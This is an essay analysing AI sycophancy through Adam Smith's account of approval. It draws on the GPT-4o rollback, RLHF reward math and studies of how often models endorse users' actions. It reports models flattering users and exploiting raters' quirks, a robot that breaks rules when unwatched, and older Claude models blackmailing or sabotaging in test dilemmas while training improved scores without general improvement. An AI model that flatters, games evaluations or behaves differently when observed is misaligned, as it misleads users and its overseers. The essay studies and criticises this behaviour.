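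The raters record which answer they prefer, and the reward model predicts their preference, but no step measures whether the letter is rude. So an answer can score well because it is good or because it appeals to raters in some other way. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as exploiting raters' quirks "to look preferable, rather than actually improving the responses".

Even a slight bias among raters can become a strong habit in the assistant. A common kind of reward model gives each answer a score, r, chosen so that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is

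P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If raters choose the flattering answer 60% of the time, it scores about 0.4 more than the frank one. The developer then trains the assistant to score highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from how it wrote before. In the standard version, successful training multiplies the odds of the flattering answer by e^(0.4/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1 and the assistant was equally likely to give either answer before training, it will then flatter the bookkeeper about 98% of the time, even though 40% of raters preferred the frank answer.

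The risk is greater when raters can't check the answer. A rater can run code to see whether it works, but she has never met the supplier and knows only the bookkeeper's side of the story. Smith thought that, for much the same reason, poets depended more on other people's opinions than mathematicians did.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT. Three days later it began to withdraw the update, which it described in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* as "overly flattering or agreeable". OpenAI's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says the updated model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

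OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them, and the weight of each affects how the model behaves. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with other changes, including some to the model's memory of users. Each change had looked like an improvement on its own, but OpenAI thinks that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

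The thumbs-down button is useful because people usually press it when something has gone wrong. But a user is often rating an answer about herself. A paid rater may know too little to judge the bookkeeper's letter, but he isn't judging his own writing.

Users' approval also affected the decision to release the update. OpenAI tried it on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy before release. It sided with the users, which it later called the wrong decision. The trial had relied partly on the same thumbs-up signals that OpenAI had used in training, so it was badly suited to detecting a problem that those signals had caused.

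It is unclear how much of this the thumbs-up button caused. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and gave no figures for how much each change contributed.

### How often assistants take the user's side

Sycophancy extends beyond one faulty update. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from several companies on more than 11,000 prompts. Among responses that clearly endorsed or rejected something the user had done or planned to do, they calculated the share that endorsed it. On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

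People endorsed the user's action in 39% of general requests for advice, and the researchers report the models' rate as 48% higher. They seem to mean percentage points, since their chart labels each model with its difference from the human figure. If so, the models endorsed the action about 87% of the time.

The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum called Am I the Asshole, where people describe a quarrel and other users vote on who was in the wrong. Voters had blamed the poster in all 2,000, but the models took the poster's side in 51% of them. A third set of prompts described harmful or dishonest actions, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto some work. The models endorsed 47% of these actions.

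The Reddit result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model answering at random would have scored about 50%. To distinguish flattery from bad judgement, we would also need to know how often the models condemned people whom the voters had cleared. The comparison on general advice is better evidence, since people had answered the same questions. But a typical model took a clear side in only 885 of its 3,027 answers, though the researchers found the same pattern when they classified the remaining answers in other ways.

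Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people to test how such answers affect readers. In the first two, participants imagined being the person Reddit users had judged wrong in a quarrel, and read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, 800 people each discussed one of their own quarrels with a chatbot for eight rounds.

| | First imagined quarrels | Second imagined quarrels | Real quarrels |
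|---|---|---|---|
| How much more "in the right" people felt after flattering replies | 62% | 43% | 25% |
| How much less willing they were to apologise or make amends | 28% | 21% | 10% |

When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of those who had read critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read flattering ones. These judgements did not differ significantly according to whether the reply was warm or machine-like, or whether participants thought a human had written it. Flattering replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may partly explain the difference.

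Participants nevertheless preferred the flattering replies, rating them 9 to 15% higher in quality. They were also 13% more likely to say they would come back with similar questions, in the two experiments for which the researchers give a percentage. They often described the flattering models as "objective" or "fair". If companies train on such preferences, or judge a product by how often people return to it, they have a commercial reason to keep the flattery.

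The experiment with real quarrels has a weakness, however, because neither chatbot judged users on the merits. The researchers told one to treat whatever the user had done as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat it as unreasonable and unacceptable. The second must have scolded some participants who had behaved well. People preferred the flattering chatbot, but we can't tell how much of the difference came from the flattery and how much from the scolding. The imagined quarrels are a fairer test of what people prefer, because the critical replies agreed with the Reddit vote, and participants still liked the flattering replies better.

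These results also describe models that companies have since replaced. In a 2025 preprint of the same study, Cheng, Lee and colleagues say that they tested models including GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 between March and August of that year. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has published more recent figures, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted in May 2026. Anthropic used an automatic classifier to look for sycophancy in conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance, and found it in 9% of them. The rate was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality.

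We can't conclude from the 9% that flattery has fallen since 2025, because Anthropic measured something different, in its own product. But the two high figures are for subjects where answers are hard to check, which is where we would expect training on approval to go wrong, though people may also press harder for agreement when they talk about their marriage or their faith.

### Approval on reflection

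After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. The bookkeeper might press thumbs-up when the assistant tells her the letter is fine, then regret the rating when the supplier calls to complain. Her later opinion is better informed, but the developer has to wait for it.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped to develop training on human ratings, has proposed an agent that would predict such opinions and act on them in advance. In Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, he describes an "approval-directed" agent, which chooses the action *a* that maximises

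V(a) = the extent to which the human operator would consider *a* a good action, upon reflection

Christiano compares training on approval with giving an AI system a goal and letting it work out how to achieve it. He thinks approval is easier to define, because judging an action takes much less reflection than judging a possible future. To judge the action well enough, the operator needs to know only what the system knows. If a diamond is in one of two boxes and the evidence favours the left one, an operator with the same evidence will approve of opening the left box, even if it turns out to be empty. Christiano also expects such an agent to shut down when told to, as long as the operator would approve.

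The approval here is hypothetical, as it is for Smith, but it comes from an operator instead of an impartial spectator. Reflection may make an operator better informed without making him impartial. If the manager were the operator, he might think for a week and still approve of an assistant that gave his nephew credit for the trainee's work.

| Whose approval | Does anyone actually give it? | Is it well informed? | Is it impartial? |
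|---|---|---|---|
| A user who presses thumbs-up | Yes | Only as far as the user is | Often not, since the answer may be about her |
| A paid rater | Yes | Limited by the rater's time and knowledge | Usually, though raters may like agreement |
| Christiano's operator | Not necessarily | Yes, if he reflects for long enough | Not necessarily |
| Smith's impartial spectator | No, we imagine it | Yes | Yes |

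To train such an agent from examples, a developer would need people to actually reflect. Arbital suggests that they might spend up to about a week on it with the help of existing AI systems, and leaves open whether they would then know enough to judge. Christiano also worries that a system trained this way would have an incentive to manipulate its ratings, and might propose actions that distort people's judgement just by being shown to them. More time to think protects the operator against clumsy flattery, but it may not help against a system good at predicting what he will find convincing at the end of the week.

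### Approval that nobody gives

Most people care somewhat about approval even when nobody is there to give it. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, attributes this to what he calls Approval Reward. He thinks part of the brain's innate reward system, which also makes eating pleasant when we are hungry, responds to how other people feel about us. We feel good when someone we like or admire is pleased with us, and we come to feel a fainter version of that pleasure when we only imagine their approval. On this account, the bookkeeper enjoys checking a ledger alone partly because she pictures, without quite noticing, what the older clerk would think if he saw her. Byrnes suspects that people imagine approval in this way thousands of times a day, and he calls the pleasure it gives them pride.

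Byrnes contrasts this with a robot whose trainer secretly presses a reward button whenever he notices it following a rule. Byrnes expects the robot to learn to be noticed following rules, and to break them when that suits it and nobody is looking. The robot's reward depends on what the trainer sees, while the bookkeeper's also depends on her own thoughts, so she can lose it by doing something shabby that only she knows about.

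This explanation of virtue resembles Mandeville's. Byrnes still has to explain why imagined approval is less rewarding when the bookkeeper knows she didn't do the work. His account is also speculative, since nobody has yet identified the groups of brain cells he thinks are responsible. But it fits Smith's remark that we want to be like the people we admire, because Byrnes thinks we care most about the approval of friends and idols.

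Training on ratings is more like the robot's button than like pride, though Byrnes allows that language models pick up some of the human pattern by imitating what people write. He isn't confident that building Approval Reward into a future AI system would make it safe. It might not stop the system from flattering people either, since he thinks the same drive produces sycophancy in humans.

### What developers aim at now

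*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes OpenAI's Model Spec as the company's formal framework for how models should behave. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the GPT-4o update, so writing the aim down wasn't enough to achieve it. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) explains how OpenAI has since revised the document. The guidance now follows five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation, and it means that models should serve what people value, within limits OpenAI sets, and ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest sign of it. If the bookkeeper asks whether her letter is rude because she wants to know, faithfulness and honesty both favour telling her, but they may conflict if she only wants reassurance.

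Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026 and uses it in training. It mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways, whereas an earlier version listed separate principles. The constitution says Claude should avoid sycophancy and should not encourage people to rely on Claude in ways they wouldn't endorse on reflection, a standard close to Christiano's test.

Anthropic has some evidence that giving reasons works better than giving examples alone. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested models on fictional dilemmas that tempted older Claude models to do things like blackmail an engineer or sabotage research. They first trained a model on about 10,000 similar cases in which an assistant resisted the temptation, but this only reduced its rate of bad behaviour on the test from 22% to 15%. The results were even worse when they used Anthropic's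 reward model at the time to select the examples, probably because it scored conduct in these situations poorly.

Training on examples in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasons lowered the rate to about 3%, and training on more of them lowered it to about 1%. But training on cases like the test didn't reduce bad behaviour in separate audits, which covered other situations. The model had become better at the test without becoming much better in general, and the researchers point out that this makes the remaining faults harder to detect. Smith had the same worry about people who want only to appear fit for society.

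Kutasov and colleagues had more success training on conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice in line with the constitution. These conversations were quite unlike the test, but they improved the score as much as the best examples of resisting temptation, with about 1/28 as much text. The resulting model also did best on an older version of Anthropic's broader assessment. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories of well-behaved AI systems cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

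The researchers studied blackmail and sabotage, so we don't know whether the same training would reduce flattery as much. To find out, a developer would have to test the assistant on kinds of questions left out of training, and have the answers checked by someone who knew whether the letter was rude.

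## Does Smith's account show that a flattering assistant is defective?

Smith wrote about people, who have feelings and care what their neighbours think of them, so an argument that works against a courtier may fail against a computer program. The word "defective" can also refer to a fault in how something works or a fault in character. A clock that runs ten minutes slow has only the first kind. Smith insists on this difference at IV.2.4, where he says that we must praise a man for a different reason from the one for which we commend a chest of drawers.

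Suppose the bookkeeper decides to leave the firm and set up on her own, using £20,000 of savings. She shows her business plan to an assistant and asks whether it is any good. Her arithmetic is right, but the plan assumes that forty local businesses will leave their present bookkeepers within three months, and she hasn't spoken to any of them. The assistant tells her the plan is brilliant.

We could object that the assistant is seeking her approval instead of responding to the plan's merit, or that an impartial spectator would condemn the answer. We could also object that she would learn nothing about the plan from the answer, which would be a fault even if the assistant had no mind.

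### Does the assistant want her approval?

In Smith's account, whether someone is vain depends on what he wants or enjoys. Training makes an assistant more likely to produce answers that people approve of, but it doesn't follow that the assistant wants approval, just as growers have bred apples to be sweet without giving apple trees a desire to please.

The philosophers Cody Turner and Nir Eisikovits call sycophancy an "artificial vice" in their paper *Programmed to Please* (2026). According to a summary of the paper, *Philosophical analysis of sycophancy as artificial vice rooted in RLHF* (2026), they borrow a distinction from Aristotle, who called a person obsequious if he pleases people for no further end, and a flatterer if he does it for his own advantage. They class the assistant as obsequious and the companies that profit from it as flatterers. This fits the bookkeeper's case quite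 well, since the company gains if she keeps subscribing. But an obsequious person wants to be liked, and the assistant may want nothing. Their article for general readers, *AI chatbots can prioritize flattery over facts*, says that AI systems are not, so far, aware of anything, and that calling them sycophantic describes their behaviour and not their character. Ryu, Kim and colleagues, in *Feeling Right vs. Being Right*, also treat human flattery as intentional and AI flattery as a by-product of training, though they think the two look much alike from outside.

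Even if we can observe only the assistant's behaviour, we can test what its answers depend on. First we keep the plan the same and change how much the user would welcome praise for it. In one conversation the bookkeeper says she wrote the plan and has dreamed of this for years. In another she says a rival wrote it and she hopes it is no good. Then we keep her hopes the same and improve the plan, so that thirty of the forty businesses have already agreed in writing to move. The table shows what we would expect from three simple kinds of assistant.

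| What she shows it | Follows merit | Follows her approval | Praises everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak plan, which she says is hers | Criticises | Praises | Praises |
| Weak plan, which she says is a rival's | Criticises | Criticises | Praises |
| Strong plan, which she says is hers | Praises | Praises | Praises |
| Strong plan, which she says is a rival's | Praises | Criticises | Praises |

We need to vary both the plan's author and its quality. If we changed only the author, an assistant that praises everything would look fair, because it would give the same answer whoever wrote the plan.

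*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compares a model's feedback on arguments, mathematical work and poems before and after the user says "I wrote" the piece. Excluding ties, the ordinary version of the model became more positive in 79.5% of comparisons, and a version with an "objective" persona did so in 64.4%. If authorship made no difference, we would expect about 50%. These percentages don't measure how much more positive the feedback became, and some of the change may have been politeness. An assistant can reasonably speak more gently when the user wrote the poem, as long as its verdict on the poem stays the same.

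An assistant may also praise a weak plan because it is a poor judge of business. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) deals with this problem by studying only questions that the model answers correctly when nobody has suggested an answer. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* compares answers to the same question with and without a user's mistaken belief, so that errors the model makes either way cancel out. We could likewise show the assistant the plan without any hint of who wrote it. If it points out the missing clients then, but not when the bookkeeper says the plan is hers, poor business judgment can't explain the difference.

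This test is easier to run on an assistant than on a person. If we watched the same person with and without an audience, she might remember the first occasion or guess what we were doing. We can restart an assistant from the same state as often as we like.

But the test doesn't reveal a motive. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) describes a mathematical model in which answers lean towards what users already believe even though nobody rewards agreement. This happens because users check an answer less carefully when it confirms what they expected. An adviser who worried only about being caught in a mistake might therefore lean the same way as one who wanted to be liked. If the assistant's answer changes with the bookkeeper's hopes, it is a bad judge of her plan, but that doesn't show that it is vain or that it wants anything at all.

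### What would the impartial spectator think?

An impartial spectator would know about the forty businesses and wouldn't care how popular the assistant was. He would judge its answer in Smith's way, by imagining himself as the person it affects. The bookkeeper is delighted at first and may hand in her notice on Monday, but she will probably resent the answer within the year. The spectator can resent it on her behalf before then, because Smith thinks we can feel resentment for someone who doesn't yet feel it or never will. In a passage that Sayre-McCord quotes, we imagine ourselves in the place of a man who has died in a fight, and feel the resentment "which we imagine he ought to feel".

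Whether she should direct it at the assistant is a separate question, and Smith gives the conditions for a proper object of resentment in *Of the Causes of This Influence of Fortune* (II.iii.1). He observes that we are briefly angry even at a stone that hurts us. A child beats it and a dog barks at it. If an object had accidentally killed a friend, we would want to destroy it and might think ourselves inhuman if we didn't, though Smith calls this an absurd sort of vengeance. A complete and proper object of resentment must be able to feel pain, and must have caused pain intentionally, from a design we disapprove of. Animals meet only some of these conditions, so they are better objects of resentment than stones, but still imperfect.

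The assistant caused the bookkeeper's loss, or at least contributed to it. If Eisikovits and Turner are right that it isn't aware of anything, it can't feel pain. Even if they are wrong, we would have to show that it misled her by design. Smith adds that resentment aims mainly at making the offender repent and understand that the person he injured didn't deserve such treatment. If the bookkeeper complains, the assistant will probably apologise and agree that she deserved better. But an assistant that tells people what they want to hear would also apologise to someone whose good plan failed because of a flood, so its apology is no more reliable than its praise.

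The people who run the company are better candidates for resentment, because they can feel and act by design. Smith says that resentment is proper when every impartial spectator entirely sympathises with it, and whether they would do so here depends on what these people knew. In II.iii.1 he says that what chiefly enrages us in a person who injures us is "the little account which he seems to make of us". If the managers knew that flattery was misleading users about their savings, and kept it because flattered users come back, then they treated the bookkeeper as if she mattered very little. If they tested for flattery and removed what they found, she has less reason to be angry with them, though she has lost the same £20,000.

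They may also have been careless. At II.iii.2.8 Smith imagines a man who throws a large stone over a wall into a public street without warning anyone or considering where it will fall. Smith thinks the man deserves some punishment even if the stone hits nobody, because he has shown contempt for other people's safety. A company that released an assistant without checking for flattery might once have said that nobody had thought of the problem, but that is a poor excuse now that researchers have published so much about sycophancy.

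Humphreys (2025), in *Human-in-the-feedback-loop*, asks whether training on many people's preferences can produce a collective epistemic vice. Such a vice is a bad habit of handling information, and the habit doesn't belong to any agent. This may describe well how the flattery arose, but it gives the bookkeeper nobody to resent. A rater who preferred the more cheerful of two comments on a poem has hardly wronged her. The company collected those ratings and decided how to use them, so it is more to blame. Eisikovits and Turner suggest that companies should have to test their models for sycophancy and publish the results, and that courts might consider holding them responsible for the harm it does. Published tests would also help to distinguish careless companies from unlucky ones.

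So the spectator may blame the makers, but he has no good reason to blame the assistant unless it is much more like a person than Eisikovits and Turner think. He can still disapprove of its answer, as he might of a badly made chest of drawers.

### What does "brilliant" tell her?

We can explain what is wrong with the answer without deciding whether anyone is to blame for it. The bookkeeper asked whether her plan was any good. If the assistant would have called it brilliant whether or not it was good, she has no more reason to believe in the plan than before she asked, just as a verdict from bribed judges gives a litigant no reason to think he was right.

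The assistant's praise gives her no information about her plan, but it harms her only if she trusts it. Suppose that three in ten plans like hers succeed and earn £40,000, while the rest lose the £20,000. Suppose also that a reader praises 80% of good plans and 20% of bad ones. If people in her position went ahead only when he praised their plans, they would gain £6,800 on average. If they gave the same trust to an assistant that praises everything, they would all go ahead and lose £2,000 on average. If they knew that it praised everything, they would ignore it and keep their jobs, neither gaining nor losing money.

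Whether uninformative praise is a defect also depends on what the bookkeeper asked for. If she had wanted a cheerful line for an invitation to her leaving party, "brilliant" would have done no harm. But she wanted an assessment, and the assistant presented its answer as one.

Then we have to say how much praise the plan deserved. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, offer a way to measure this, which in its simplest form is

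excess praise = max(0, praise given − praise warranted)

One way to estimate how much praise someone's work warrants is by how far its quality exceeds what we would expect of that person. Telling a five-year-old "great job" for a correct sum is fine, but telling an engineer the same thing is excessive. Smith called people vain if they wanted more praise than they deserved, and by this measure anyone who gives such excessive praise has a matching fault.

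Vennemeyer and colleagues found excessive praise in 15.1% of replies from GPT-5.4 and 12.0% of those from Claude Sonnet 4.6, neither of which is now its maker's latest model. Claude's rate was 0.3% on chemistry questions but 41.9% on moral reasoning. The bookkeeper's plan falls somewhere between the two, since it combines sums that anyone can check with a prediction, which can't be looked up, that forty businesses will like her.

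The measure isn't quite what she needs. An assistant that never praised anything would score perfectly, but she would learn as little from it as from one that praised everything. Adjusting praise to the person can mislead her too. The plan may be very good for a first attempt by someone who has never run a business, but she will owe the same rent as an experienced owner. Vennemeyer and colleagues also accept that what counts as excessive praise is a normative judgement. Two teachers with over thirty years' experience, whom they asked to judge, agreed with each other moderately well and with the researchers rather less well. A developer still has to choose whose standard to use, which is Smith's problem of whose approval counts. But even without an exact standard, we can see that something is wrong when the assistant gives the weak plan and the strong one the same praise.

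### What if she would rather be flattered?

The bookkeeper might know all this and want the praise anyway. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a set of tests for undesirable behaviour in AI systems, doesn't count flattery as a fault if the user explicitly asked for it, for example by telling the assistant to be their "hype person". This seems right as far as it goes. An assistant that cheers at the bookkeeper's request misleads her no more than an actor does, and if she is pleased by praise she knows she hasn't earned, then by Smith's standard the fault is her own vanity.

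But most people who prefer flattering answers haven't made this choice. The participants in Cheng and colleagues' study trusted the flattering models, so they presumably wanted praise they took to be honest. We can't treat their preference as consent to flattery, just as we can't say that a man who enjoys a forged Vermeer he thinks is real has agreed to buy a forgery.

Eylon and Heyd doubt that we can enjoy flattery purely as flattery. They think that someone who sees through it is pleased either because it shows she is important enough to flatter or because she detects some honest admiration in it. An assistant that praises everyone can't give the bookkeeper either pleasure. But people like hearing a recorded fitness instructor tell them they are doing great, so perhaps we need less to enjoy flattery than Eylon and Heyd think.

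Her consent also doesn't cover anyone else. If half of the £20,000 belongs to her husband, she can't agree on his behalf that the assistant should describe the plan to him as brilliant. *FIGS* (2026), another test for sycophancy, includes a similar case, in which a user has cracked a borrowed kiln and wants a newsletter line saying that Saturday's firing "went as planned". The test gives its worst score to text whose whole purpose is to conceal what the user wants hidden, even though she asked for it.

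### Could the praise be kind?

A friend might call the plan brilliant because the bookkeeper has had a miserable year and needs some confidence. Encouragement can be useful, especially to a beginner who would otherwise give up, so developers may lose something useful if they remove too much of it. Simanaitis (2026) quotes a letter to *Science* in which Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University warns that reducing sycophancy could make assistants seem less empathetic. Conversely, training models to be warmer can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

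However, the assistant can be warm about the bookkeeper and accurate about the plan. It could say that she has costed everything carefully, and then ask how many of the forty businesses she has spoken to. *FIGS* gives its best score to replies that surround an independent assessment with mild praise for how someone went about a task. Some evidence also suggests that this kind of praise does more good. Vennemeyer and colleagues cite psychological research that links praise for effort or method with persistence, and praise for being brilliant with a sense of worth that depends on success.

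Eisikovits and Turner say that a chatbot, like a person, can be tactful without being sycophantic. Eylon and Heyd say that tact means leaving things unsaid to spare someone embarrassment, while flattery means saying things that would have been better left unsaid. Leaving things unsaid works well for a colleague's new haircut but badly for the business plan, because an assistant that tactfully failed to mention the missing clients could cost the bookkeeper as much as one that flattered her. The kindest answer has to include the bad news, at least until she has decided what to do with her money.

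### Could the assistant be the spectator?

If the trouble with the assistant is that it follows the bookkeeper's hopes, we might try to build one that judges her plan as an impartial spectator would. Tomczak (2023), in *Artificial intelligence moral agent as Adam Smith's impartial spectator*, proposes something like this for moral decisions. Our own imagined spectator can't know more than we do, and we have experienced only a few of the situations people get into. A model trained on a much wider range of cases could supplement our judgement where we know it is weak. Tomczak wants such a tool to be free of partial feelings, so that it doesn't just repeat our starting assumptions back to us, as a flattering assistant does.

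Tomczak acknowledges that a model that has learned only from our society may share its prejudices and could strengthen them by repeating them to us. He also thinks that the tool would need to understand emotions, since there is no true sympathy without them, and that we would remain responsible for our decisions. He adds that even if the tool could explain itself, we might be unable to tell whether its judgement or our own was better justified.

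These problems are worse for questions whose answers can't be checked against results. If the assistant is too pessimistic about new businesses, the bookkeeper can compare its forecast with what happened to other bookkeepers who went out on their own. She has no such check if she asks whether it would be wrong to take three of her employer's clients with her. If the makers and their raters happen to admire bold entrepreneurs, the assistant may tell her that an impartial observer would see no harm in taking the clients, and she couldn't easily find out whose opinion she was hearing.

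Cosmos Institute's *The Artificial Spectator* argues that an accurate artificial spectator would be bad for us too. When we ask what an impartial observer would think of our conduct, we have to imagine other people's points of view, and we get better at this with practice. The essay compares leaving this to a machine with sending someone else to the gym to make us stronger. It warns that people might become able to receive moral judgements but unable to make them, and that flattery makes it harder to resist handing over the task.

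This is a good reason for the bookkeeper not to let an assistant decide about her employer's clients, but it isn't a reason never to ask. The essay says that Smith insisted on keeping the process internal, but that is only half of his view. At III.3.38 he says that the man within often needs the presence of a real spectator to wake him up, and that we learn self-command best from the one who will show us "the least sympathy and indulgence". The essay also allows that AI is useful for questions of fact, such as why the sea is salty. How often new bookkeeping businesses fail is also a question of fact. The bookkeeper could ask the assistant that, ask it to argue her employer's side, and then judge for herself.

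### An assistant too sure of itself

A developer who took Smith's ranking of motives seriously might try to make an assistant that aimed only to deserve approval, but such an assistant could be worse than a flatterer. Smith says at III.2.8 that a wise man who is perfectly sure he has acted well needs no confirmation from anyone else. If the assistant treated its own assessments that way, it would tell the bookkeeper that her plan was weak and keep saying so whatever she replied.

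Smith's wise man isn't as indifferent as this makes him sound, since he still takes care to avoid blame. He also has good reason to listen whenever he is uncertain, and an assistant reading a four-page plan knows very little about the town or the bookkeeper. If she answers that she has spoken to twelve of the businesses and eight have agreed to move, the assistant should change its mind, but if she says only that the assistant is being negative, it should politely keep its view. *EUDAIMONIA* likewise counts a change of position as sycophantic when the user has pushed back without offering new evidence.

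Some cases fall awkwardly between these two. If she says, "I know this town and you don't", she gives the assistant a little evidence, because it is true. But a mistaken person would say it just as confidently. The assistant might reasonably become a little less sure about the forty businesses and suggest that she call five of them before she resigns.

### What Smith adds to harm and honesty

We might not need Smith to criticise the assistant, since it has told the bookkeeper something false and may cost her £20,000. Eisikovits and Turner rest much of their case on harms. They think sycophancy makes it harder for people to know the truth and see their own weaknesses, gives them bad habits for dealing with others, and threatens democracies, which depend on officials hearing bad news. These objections are serious, but an assistant's flattery isn't always false or harmful.

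| What happens | Does she lose money? | Is the praise false? | Does it depend on the plan's merit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plan is weak, and she believes the praise | Probably | Yes | No |
| The plan is weak, and she ignores the praise | No | Yes | No |
| The plan is strong, and the assistant praises every plan | Probably not | No | No |
| The plan is weak, and the assistant praises only her arithmetic | Probably | No | No |

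When the plan is strong, the assistant's praise is true, and the bookkeeper goes on to do well. Yet if she later learns that the assistant calls every plan brilliant, she will feel that it never really praised hers. Eylon and Heyd say much the same of human flatterers who happen to tell the truth. They complain that modern moral theories treat flattery as just another form of deception and so overlook what is distinctive about it.

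Someone who relies on honesty could reply that it involves more than not saying false things. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" for talk that shows no concern for truth, and an assistant that praises every plan fits that description well. If honesty also rules out bullshit, we could condemn all four answers without mentioning Smith. The complaint about evidence doesn't depend on Smith's theory of feeling either, since a philosopher who rests morality on reason can do the same arithmetic.

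Smith's account explains why the bookkeeper should mind the flattery. She wants her plan to be good, and wanted the praise partly as a sign that it was. If people wanted only praise, an assistant that gave them as much as they liked would be an excellent product, and nobody would care that it gave everyone the same praise. Smith's account also gives a reason to worry about flattery that does no immediate damage, because we learn to judge ourselves partly from people who disagree with us. A commentator in Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* similarly says that asking real people for advice causes friction that we dislike but learn from. If the bookkeeper takes every draft, quarrel and plan to an assistant that admires them all, she may gradually lose the practice she needs to tell which of them deserve admiration.

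This reason won't persuade someone who really doesn't care whether her plans are good. For her, the flattering assistant does its job, and we can object only on behalf of other people, such as the husband who owns half the savings.
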